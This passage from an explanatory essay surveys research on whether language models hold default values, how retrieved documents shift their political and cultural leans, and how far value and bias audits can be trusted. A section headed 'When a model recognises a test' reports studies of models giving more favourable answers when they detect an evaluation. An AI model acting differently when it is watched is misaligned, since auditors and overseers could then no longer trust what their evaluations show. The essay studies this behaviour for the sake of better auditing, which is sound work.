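A model may not have default values at all, since the language, the task and a line in the system prompt can all change its answer. Trhlik and colleagues come close to this view. They describe a model's preferences as a family of stances, one for each context, and argue that a question asked on its own is just another context. In their data, such questions produced formal, heavily hedged reasoning, much like a school essay. In research for the Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) similarly found that most models split a sum of money equally by default, but that reframing the situation or steering the activations moved them towards maximising the payoff.

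The counterargument is that models still have default answers, even if prompts can change them. The five open models that Eren and colleagues tested come from three companies, yet when the prompt named no country, their answers all fell in the same small region of the map. In the 63-item study, the models' answers kept returning towards the same four countries even when the prompt named another.

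Research on the models' internals only partly supports this reply. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identified a direction in the activations of two models that tracks which tasks they prefer, including when a prompt gives them a different persona. This suggests that one mechanism serves many personas. It doesn't show that the personas share any values, because the direction tracks whatever the current persona prefers.

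Even consistent preferences may not affect everything a model does. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex multi-step tasks. A default may therefore matter much more when someone asks a model whether to move abroad than when they have it book the flight.

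The two replies are compatible if a default is a tendency within a setting. A product's overall lean is then a weighted average over the settings where people use it, much like the average over cultures in the training text.

Suppose a model recommends the job in 90% of replies to bare English questions, 70% of replies in Hindi and 55% of video scripts. If those settings make up 60%, 20% and 20% of a product's use, the model recommends the job in 79% of replies overall. If video scripts make up 60% and the other two 20% each, the figure is 65%. An audit that used only bare English questions would give 90% for both products. The model does favour the job in all three settings, but the audit would overstate how often it does so in either product.

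## What can retrieved documents correct, and what can they not?

Prompts and steering work with what a model has already learned, whereas retrieval augmentation adds outside documents. If the user with the job offer mentions that their parents live in Penang, the system can look up the cost of home care there, which the model may have learned wrongly or not at all.

A typical system works in six steps, and each one involves a judgement that the user rarely sees.

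| Step | What the system decides | In the job question |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the query | What the question is about | A search for "elder care from abroad" takes the move for granted |
| Choosing the collection | Whose writing can serve as a source | Expatriate forums and a health ministry offer different material |
| Ranking | What makes a document relevant | Articles that share the user's wording may come first |
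| Selecting passages | How much space each consideration gets | Four of five passages might be about salaries |
| Settling conflicts | Which source to believe | Two websites give different prices for the same care |
| Writing the answer | What to mention and how much it matters | The same passages can support going or staying |

### From the question to a list of documents

People's existing beliefs influence their search terms, and search engines then reinforce those beliefs by returning narrowly relevant results. PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* describes 21 experiments on this effect with nearly 10,000 participants. The underlying paper, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), reports that prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had limited success,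 but changing a search engine or chatbot to give broader results encouraged people to update their beliefs.

Software that rewrites the query could broaden it too, but often changes little. In *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), simple rewriting by a language model lengthened queries from an average of 7.3 words to 8.3 and kept 57% of the original terms. If a user asks how to stop feeling guilty about leaving their parents, a rewrite like this can easily keep the assumption that they will leave.

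Ranking can then favour documents that agree with the user. Many systems convert the query and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rank the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems and one that matches keywords. The tests used about 17,000 news articles, split equally between left-leaning and right-leaning sources, and 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair concerned the same aspect of the same story, but one was slanted to the left and the other to the right. For example, one question was how a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers, and the other was how many jobs it would eliminate.

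All six systems tended to return articles that matched the question's slant, including for real questions from Reddit. In a separate test on health questions, all six ranked the correct doctor's reply lower when the question was in African American Language, a variety of English. The researchers didn't test family values, but a user who writes about "duty" and one who writes about "putting my life on hold" could well get different articles from the same collection.

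However it ranks documents, a system can retrieve only what its collection contains. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model answered questions about the culture of the Hakka people in Taiwan more accurately when it could draw on selected sources written by the community. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), adding statements about everyday cultural knowledge to prompts helped most when the statements were in the culture's own language.

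### What web search improved

Searching the whole web helps most with facts that a small collection of documents lacks. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of answering questions about culture: without documents, with entries from a collection the researchers had built from four cultural datasets, and with Google Search. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2 7B, all small models from 2024, but could test web search only with Gemini.

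To search the collection, software turned each prompt into a query and fetched the closest entries. In some runs, the model then checked each entry and discarded those it classified as irrelevant. For web search, Google's software generated the query and added text from the pages it found.

The first test had about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries. Gemini did best with web search, which raised its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. With the best version of the collection, it reached only 62.9%. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid without documents but correctly chose "coffee" (the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club) with web search.

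In some runs with the collection, Gemini also got this right, although none of the retrieved entries mentioned the club. With the relevance check, it received only one entry, which was about Ethiopian sport in general. The researchers suggest that this entry steered the model away from answers from other countries. A document can therefore bring out knowledge the model already has, much as naming Japan did in the pumpkin example.

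The collection was less reliable for the other models. It helped GPT-4o-mini on this test, but OLMo did no better with it than without documents. In a second test, about whether a character's behaviour in a story was socially acceptable, the collection often returned an entry on the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. The collection was also skewed towards the United States, the subject of about 19% of the entries in one of its sources, CultureAtlas, and 25% in another, CultureBank.

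Web search also made Gemini considerably more likely to stereotype people by nationality than it was without documents. About 4,600 questions each described a person by a single trait, such as being "a fighter", and asked Gemini to pick the person's nationality or answer "unsure". Only "unsure" counted as correct, since a trait doesn't reveal a nationality. Gemini may have treated web pages that repeat a stereotype as evidence for it.

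Finally, the team asked Gemini for short stories set in each of the ten countries, such as one about people of different ages sharing a meal. Nine raters from each culture scored the stories from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed they were. Scores did not differ significantly between the three methods (*F* = 0.18, *p* = 0.827). *F* is the ratio of the variation between methods to the variation expected by chance, so a value well below 1 is no evidence of a real difference. No method worked significantly better for particular cultures either.

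The story test may understate what search can do, because Gemini with web search sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked those responses down. Some stories written with documents did name more local dishes and games. The tests were also entirely in English. Still, advice about leaving one's parents is closer to the open-ended stories than to the quiz, so a higher quiz score doesn't guarantee better advice.

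### When the documents lean one way

A model that seems unbiased on its own can become biased when it reads biased documents. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested 16 models on questions about stereotypes. In one example, the models were told that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and asked who the secretary was. The correct answer is "unknown". They subtracted the percentage of answers that went against the stereotype from the percentage that followed it, so an even-handed model would score 0.

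The researchers built a collection of 64,142 sentences from datasets of stereotypes and their opposites. When the models retrieved only stereotyped sentences, all 16 scored higher on the gender questions than without retrieval. The score of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest instruction-tuned model, rose from −0.45 to 12.21. The paper reports that sentences with the opposite slant lowered every model's score, but its table shows small rises for three.

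A real collection would rarely be so one-sided, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The effect was much weaker when the question contained enough information to settle the answer, which the job question never does. The slant of the documents is therefore likely to matter most for questions like it.

Instructions in the prompt did not reliably reduce bias. One instruction, to ignore stereotypes, lowered GPT-3.5's bias score to 0 but made two Qwen models worse. Having another model first rewrite the documents as a neutral summary reduced bias in all four models tested, but whoever builds the summariser has to decide what counts as neutral.

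Retrieved documents can also reduce a model's political lean. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to 200 political questions. The document collection had equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. Scores range from −1 (every answer liberal) to +1 (every answer conservative), and a refusal counts as 0. The last two columns leave out refusals and are calculated from the paper's figures.

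| Model | Refusals, no documents | Refusals, one document | Score, no documents | Score, one document | Answers only, no documents | Answers only, one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | −0.72 | −0.30 | −0.72 | −0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.5% | 0% | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89% | 15.5% | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.91 | −0.20 |

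By the paper's own score, the balanced collection reduced the lean of Llama and Qwen but slightly increased that of Mistral and Gemma. The increase comes from the refusals. Without documents, Gemma answered only 22 of the 200 questions, and 21 of those answers were liberal. With a document, it answered most of the questions, and its answers were much more evenly split. The comparison isn't exact, because the few questions Gemma answered without documents may have been unusual.

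In the gender test, the collection held biographies of historical figures, most of them men, and the models had to choose between a man and a woman who had both worked in a given occupation. With retrieval, Llama's score went from −0.07, close to even, to −0.80, meaning it chose the man about nine times in ten. Mistral refused all of these questions without a document, but only 0.9% of them with one. Retrieval can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as supply material for a biased answer.

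Zhao and colleagues found that a simple equation describes the effect of a single document fairly well:

*R* = *w* × *E* + *L*

*R* is the lean of the answers, *E* is the lean of the retrieved documents, *w* is how strongly the model follows them, and *L* is the lean that remains in the answers when the documents are balanced. With several documents, each position in the prompt has its own *w*. Suppose *w* = 0.5 and *L* = −0.3. Balanced documents (*E* = 0) leave the answers at −0.3. Bringing *R* to 0 would require *E* = 0.6, or four conservative documents for every liberal one. If *L* were −0.6, *E* would have to be 1.2, which is impossible because *E* can't exceed 1.

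A developer may therefore have to choose between balanced sources and balanced answers. Some models will also keep part of their lean whatever the system retrieves. Because *w* and *L* differ between models, giving several models the same documents can help show which leans come from the models themselves.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Models often follow a document over their own knowledge, even when the document is wrong. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave two models factual questions with sets of facts from Wikidata, some of which they had altered to point to a wrong answer. After reading altered facts, Qwen3.5-35B gave the right answer to only 8.2% of the questions it answered correctly without documents, and Llama-3.1-8B to only 12.0%. When the models first wrote out their own knowledge, these figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%, so they evidently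 had knowledge that they hadn't used.

Always trusting the model's memory would not be a good solution, since documents are often right when the model is wrong. Pham and Tran show why any fixed rule has this problem. Give a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a share π of the documents are right, the average score of a fixed rule is

*S*(π) = π × *S*(1) + (1 − π) × *S*(0)

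where *S*(1) is its score when all the documents are right and *S*(0) its score when they are all wrong. Many of the methods they tested with Qwen scored around +0.7 with correct facts and −0.7 with altered ones. Such a method averages 0.56 if 90% of documents are right but only 0.14 if 60% are. Qwen's score without documents was about zero, so following the documents pays only when more than about half of them are right. A good decision needs an estimate of π, which depends on the collection and can't be read off a single document.

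Commercial models newer than those in the bias studies also follow mistaken documents. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call this "context compliance". Given documents with deliberate errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly. Telling it to override documents that contradicted established facts raised this to 73.5%. Asking it to state the documents' answer and its own, then find the premise on which they differed, raised it to 78.1%. Three Claude models started at 76% to 79% and improved by 2 to 5 percentage points with the second method.

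Documents can also contradict one another. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents that supported one answer or the other. Models changed their answers more often when given several paraphrases of a single argument than when given the same kind of support from separate sources. A news agency's report that appears on many websites could therefore outweigh several independent accounts. Documents near the start of the prompt also had more influence than later ones. Larger models generally changed their answers less, although size explained less than half of the variation between models.

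Asking the model which document it relied on is not a reliable way to find out. Naphade removed each document in turn to see which removal changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer most. When asked which document had mattered most, the model named that document on only 26% of questions.

Better rules for settling conflicts between documents would help when two documents give different prices for a care home in Penang, since one price may be out of date, but not when two articles disagree about whether children should stay near their parents or parents should let them go. Pham and Tran's π, the share of documents that give the right answer, can't be calculated for that second question because it has no right answer.

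### How accurate documents can give a one-sided answer

An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side because of what it leaves out, as with the two replies about the job in the first section.

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, studied this in American political news. Each of their 1,907 questions came with three articles on the same story, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. The researchers split answers based on each article into about 71,400 individual facts. They labelled a fact as biased if only one side included it and including it could sway a reader, even if it was true. Then they gave models all three articles and checked which facts appeared in the answers.

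In a comparison of eight open models from 2023 to 2025, biased facts made up about 8% to 12% of the answers. Newer and larger models did no better overall. Four models in the main test reproduced slightly more of the biased facts from right-leaning articles than from centrist ones, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. The labels are also uncertain, because human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were biased. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a slanted selection of facts carries over into answers than that this favours one political side.

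Attempts to remove the slant mostly made the answers less informative. Preference training with DPO reduced the share of biased facts in Qwen2-7B's answers from 10% to 2.4%, but mainly by teaching the model to say less. The share of unbiased facts that the answers covered also fell, from 54% to 21%.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, found that adding accurate documents from one side of a controversy to a collection moved the answers of all four models in their cross-company test towards that side. Because the documents were accurate, checking them for errors would not have revealed the problem. Selecting a mix of supporting, opposing and neutral documents removed most of the shift, and worked better than only instructing the model to weigh both sides.

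That remedy suits a yes-or-no controversy, but for the job question someone has to decide which considerations belong on each side. An article on loneliness among emigrants and one on the cost of nursing care both count against going, but they concern different people's welfare. A system that selects two documents "against" might include either or both.

### Costs, laws and norms do not supply the weights

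The first section's calculation favours the job when the weight of career relative to family exceeds the threshold *f* / *c*, which was 4/6, or two-thirds. If the system finds that reliable home care is available in Penang at a price the new salary would cover, and this reduces the loss to the parents, *f*, from 4 to 2, the threshold falls to one-third.

The recommendation changes from staying to going for a user who gives career half the weight of family, although their values have not changed, but staying is still better for a user who gives career a fifth of the weight. Retrieval can correct a recommendation that rested on wrong facts, which is often valuable. Information about local law can also change the recommendation, since some countries require adult children to support their parents. But the documents have changed only *c* and *f*, and the system still needs a ratio of the two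 weights to compare with the threshold.

Surveyed norms don't supply that ratio. A system could retrieve the Chinese survey figures on the duty to care for an ill parent, but the model might not apply the norm. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that knew about a cultural taboo but still broke it when an English question didn't mention it directly. Even if the model applied the norm, it would still have to decide how much of a career the duty outweighs.

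Even a person's own questionnaire answers predict such decisions poorly. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a standard values questionnaire, then ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model matched the situational values to the questionnaire's categories, and errors in that step could have hidden part of the connection between the answers and the rankings.

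The order of values also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153 on the study's scale), but gave self-direction much more weight on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). The job question is both a personal life choice and a family matter, so the advice could depend on which set of priorities the system retrieves. If the system needs these weights, asking the user about this decision would probably be more informative than looking up a survey of their country.

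## How far can an audit's tests be trusted?

Survey comparisons, ratings of advice and tests with slanted documents are all audits, and they follow similar steps. The auditor chooses criteria, writes prompts, collects the model's answers, scores them and compares the scores with a standard.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's advice about jobs abroad treats sons and daughters alike. They might write 50 versions of the question, collect 20 answers to each, and have another model sort the answers into "go", "stay" and "neither". A model that tells 78% of sons and 78% of daughters to go would meet this audit's standard of equal treatment, but the same answers could do badly in an audit that compared them with survey data from Nigeria.

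Scoring adds errors of its own. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, such as unquestioning submission to authority, and used a panel of three other models to judge written answers. Compared with human labels, the panel caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

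*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Here *q* is the share of answers the judges flag, *T* the share of authoritarian answers they catch, *F* the share of other answers they flag by mistake, and *p* the estimated share of answers that are authoritarian. If the judges flag 10% of answers, the estimate is 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%. If *F* were really 5%, the estimate would fall to about 15%.

### What auditors can see

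The auditor's access also limits what an audit can establish. The categories below come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What this can establish about values |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How the system answers the chosen prompts |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers | How close the model came to answering differently |
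| White-box | Weights and activations, with the option of further training | Whether the model contains knowledge or tendencies that its answers don't show |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, the developer's own tests | Where a lean may have come from |

Other writers define the access categories differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as seeing a product's system prompts, logs and retrieval collection, but not the inside of the model. An audit report therefore needs to name the access category and list what the auditor saw.

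*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system people use. But black-box access can't show which of several possible causes produced a lean. Bladon and Bent could tell that much of Qwen's preference for China arose after pretraining only because Alibaba had also released the base model. An auditor limited to outputs also sees only the answers to their own prompts, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows those prompts can fix the answers without fixing the underlying problem.

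### How much the wording and format matter

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for an answer's full text instead of its number. Neither change alters what the question means, yet on a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

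Khan and colleagues also found that the answer options can determine whether a model seems to have a preference at all. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When they had GPT-4o compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again ranked them. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

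Khan and colleagues treat the ranking as largely a product of the forced choice. But a model that declares all lives equal when given that option may still rank people when a task requires it, such as drawing up a shortlist. The two scales measure different things, so an audit that uses only one doesn't establish what the result would be on the other. This test also covered only GPT-4o.

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) put the ten questions of the Inglehart–Welzel map to five models in four ways: with the survey's own options, with the same options in reverse order, as an open question with an instruction to take a clear stance, and as an open question that invited the model to express itself freely. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person from a particular country. The table shows how closely the answers to English prompts matched German survey answers, on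 a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Survey options | Options reversed | Open, clear stance | Open, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 75 | 62 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 75 | 60 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 69 | 75 | 59 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 64 | 60 | 75 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 56 | 66 | 62 | 68 |

DeepSeek-R1 appears to match German culture far better than Llama does when the models choose from the survey's options, but the two are level when they answer freely. Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer openly, and for Germany and the United States, one of the open formats gave the best score in eight of ten cases. However, the study used only ten questions, and its results for Bangladesh contain an error. Most of the scores for Bengali prompts repeat those for English prompts, shifted by one column, so at least one set must be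 wrong.

Even the way software picks words from the model's probabilities can change an audit's result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had four small models explain their reasoning before answering 143 survey questions. The mean squared difference between American answers and those of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was 0.022 when the model sampled its words and 0.188 when it always took the most likely next word. The difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069, so an auditor could report that the same model was close to American opinion or further from it than Germans are from Iranians.

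### Are the answers consistent enough to measure?

The order and labels of the answer options caused some of the worst problems in older and smaller models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the model's choice. *QSTN* (2025) describes tests in which all nine models favoured the last option, although larger models were steadier. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a 3.5-billion-parameter model's average answers by about 0.20, where the possible range was 0 to 1.

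Moore, Deshpande and Yang came to a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). They wrote about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then compared answers from GPT-4o and several open models with at least 34 billion parameters across paraphrases, translations, related questions on the same topic, and multiple-choice and open versions of a question. On paraphrases and related questions, the models were about as consistent as the 165 people who took the same test, or more so. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

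These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Moore and colleagues mainly varied the wording, while most of the critics varied the presentation of the options. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues varied both in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. On questions about values and politics, this share averaged 0.888 for paraphrases, 0.771 for new option labels and 0.328 for reordered options.

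The last figure is probably too low. The average for reordered options was also only 0.485 on factual questions, where a model that can answer correctly should usually do so whatever the order. The paper explains how answers were matched after the labels changed but describes no such step for reordered value questions, so part of the drop may come from comparing the options' letters instead of their content.

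Newer models seem much less sensitive to the order of options. When Einwiller and colleagues reversed the options in their questionnaires, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.93 with the original ones, and the average score hardly changed. An unchanged average can hide changes in individual answers, which *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined directly. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, 12 of which used the reverse order. GPT-5 mini was an exception, and in one yes-or-no format its answers moved 23 percentage points towards the last option. Auditors can cancel much of this effect by using each order half the time.

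### From questionnaires to ordinary requests

A model can answer a test question the same way every time and still behave differently when someone asks it for help. Einwiller and colleagues tested this with 1,000 realistic requests, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. They then checked whether the models that scored as more authoritarian on simpler tests also wrote more authoritarian texts.

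| Simpler test | Correlation with realistic requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed options | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Same questionnaire, written answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Choosing an action in a short scenario | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The comparison covers only 14 models, so the intervals are wide and the advantage of written answers is uncertain. But the fixed-option questionnaire gave no usable indication of what the models would write. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. Giving a model a demographic persona shifted its questionnaire answers much as one would expect from people, but did not shift its responses to everyday queries in the same way.

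Evidence from recent models supports a gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour in ordinary use more strongly than it supports the early findings about option order. This gap weakens the survey comparisons that placed models' values near those of Finland or the Netherlands, because those surveys used fixed options. The advice a model writes is better evidence of the values it shows in ordinary use, although it can still change with the task.

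### When a model declines to answer

A model asked about a career abroad may reply that only the user can decide. An auditor who records this reply as "no lean" assumes the model would have been neutral if it had answered.

*PRISM* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) avoids this by asking for an essay instead of an opinion. The model writes an essay on a statement from a questionnaire, and another model rates whether the essay agrees, disagrees, stays neutral or refuses the task. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi applied this method to 21 models, using the Political Compass test. Refusals fell from 13% with direct questions to 1% with essays, and most of the models leaned left and liberal.

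Claude 2.1 refused 83% of the direct questions but only 1% of the essays. Of its essays, 52% were neutral, so in this case the indirect method found a good deal of real balance. GPT-4, by contrast, was neutral or refused on 63% of the direct questions but on only 4% of the essays. The paper reports that essays also produced fewer neutral results on average, 6% against 9% for direct questions, but its figures for individual models average about 10% for essays.

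Refusals and neutral answers are useful data in their own right, since a company might want a product that stays out of politics. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, therefore model avoidance separately from bias. They collected 105 answers to each of 105 political statements from every model they tested. The first stage estimates the probability that a model avoids a given statement:

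*P*(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(θ − β)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid taking a position, β is the tendency at which a model would avoid this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid it from models that answer it. The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a slip because it would allow negative probabilities. The second stage estimates a left–right lean from only the remaining answers.

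ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 92.55% of the statements and a very small Llama model avoided 55.02%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less biased than earlier studies suggested. But models that seldom take sides may still have a political lean. ChatGPT's lean had to be estimated from about 7% of its replies, and it was compared with versions the team had trained to be partisan, so it could fall between them without being neutral. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Gemma without documents also avoided most political questions, but nearly all of the few answers it gave were liberal.

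Suppose that out of 100 replies about the job, 42 recommend going, 18 recommend staying and 40 avoid the question. Of the 60 that give a recommendation, 70% favour going. If the model had answered the other 40, the overall share in favour of going could have been anywhere from 42% to 82%. Readers can work out this range if an audit reports all three counts, but not if it reports only a single score.

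Some replies that look like hedges also take a position. Kabir and colleagues classed some answers about abortion as impossible to score, including one that called it a decision to be "left up to the individual woman". Many people who oppose abortion would consider that a clear answer to whether abortion is justifiable.

### Bias that direct questions miss

Models can also answer direct questions about bias correctly and still show bias in other tasks. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 existing bias tests. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

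They then adapted a psychological test of automatic associations. The model receives a mixed list of words, half about careers and half about family, and has to write a name such as Ben or Julia after each. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben, plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.57. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype.

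Across eight models, the team found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes involving race, gender, religion and health. In a second set of tests, the models made decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for the lower-status jobs. The bias was weaker in these decisions than in the word lists, but it is more worrying because people might act on such recommendations.

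*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before. The average bias score was 0.488 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.299 with it. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.589 to 0.181, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1. But reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. An audit of one model can therefore produce different results depending on whether reasoning is switched on.

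The word test is also limited because it makes the model pair words with names without any other information, so a stereotype may be the only pattern it can use. The test shows that the association exists, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the model gives daughters and sons different advice about leaving their parents.

### When a model recognises a test

An indirect task may also look less like a test, which matters if models behave better when they recognise one. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models give more socially desirable answers on personality questionnaires when they can infer that they are being assessed. Survey questions about values are easy to recognise, and many questionnaires are public, so they may be in the training data.

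*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether knowing they are being evaluated changes how biased models are. In a task where models' own values could bias their answers, the researchers began each prompt with a note saying it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all of the models. Without it, most showed little sign of recognising the test, and the researchers argue that the note would have changed nothing if the models had already been treating the task as a test. The results without the note are therefore probably sound, but a more obvious test could make the same models look less biased than they are.

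Other evidence points to a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same when they state that they are being tested. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model that notices a test may therefore behave as usual, while one that is explicitly told about the test changes its answers. Even so, the paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

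Auditors can run the same prompts with and without a note telling the model that it is being tested. A large difference between the answers would show that the note affects them. No difference would be harder to interpret, since the model might have recognised the test both times.

### What 1,000 clean results can rule out

Suppose an auditor looks for a clear failure, such as telling users that their parents' needs don't matter, and finds none in 1,000 prompts. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

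(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.003

If an auditor runs 1,000 prompts and finds no failures, the model could still fail in up to 0.3% of conversations, or about 30,000 in 10 million. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of prompts, so 10,000 clean results would lower it to about 3,000 failures. To rule out more than ten failures, the auditor would need about three million prompts, all with clean results.

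This calculation assumes that the judges catch every failure. If they caught only 38%, as the panel in *AuAu* did, a model with no flags in 1,000 answers could still fail about 0.8% of the time, or nearly 80,000 times.

The prompts also have to be independent. If the auditor made them by lightly rewording 50 basic questions, and rewordings of the same question tend to succeed or fail together, the test may provide little more information than 50 independent prompts, which would put the limit near 6%.

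Most importantly, the prompts must resemble real use. If a model fails in 10% of conversations in one language other than English, never fails in any other language, and that language accounts for 2% of use, it will fail in 0.2% of all conversations, or 20,000 out of 10 million. English prompts would not reveal any of these failures, whether the audit used 1,000 or many more.

### Comparing two versions of a question

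Audits are more reliable when they test for a specific difference. To check how a model treats sons and daughters, an auditor can send the job question 1,000 times from "an only son" and 1,000 times from "an only daughter", with everything else identical. If the model tells 62% of the sons and 51% of the daughters to go, the gap is 11 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points, assuming the replies are independent.

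The auditor can report this gap between answers about sons and daughters without a survey or a theory of how much a career should count against family. Features of the prompt that affect both sets of answers equally, such as its length or the order of the options, largely cancel out. The result still applies only to this question, in this language and setting, and it doesn't show whether the model answers users in Lagos and Oslo differently.

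Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design of such a test in advance, as many social scientists do, which makes it harder for an auditor to try several formats and publish the most striking one. The published report should give the prompts, the model version, the settings, the scoring method and the number of refusals. If the developer later changes the model, other auditors can run the same 2,000 prompts and see whether the gap has closed.

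## Why does correcting what an audit finds not leave a neutral model?

Suppose the developer retrains the model, and a second audit finds no gap between sons and daughters. The developer has removed a bias, but the model still tells the same share of each group to take the job. That share could be 62%, 51% or 10%, and someone has to decide whether it is right.

### The argument against a fully neutral model

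The argument has four steps:

1. Facts alone do not settle some of the questions people ask.
2. A useful answer to such a question ranks the considerations involved.
3. Correcting a model's ranking requires a target, meaning another ranking to move it towards.
4. Choosing that target is a value judgement.

If all four hold, a correction replaces one value judgement with another. The new one may be much better, but it isn't neutral.

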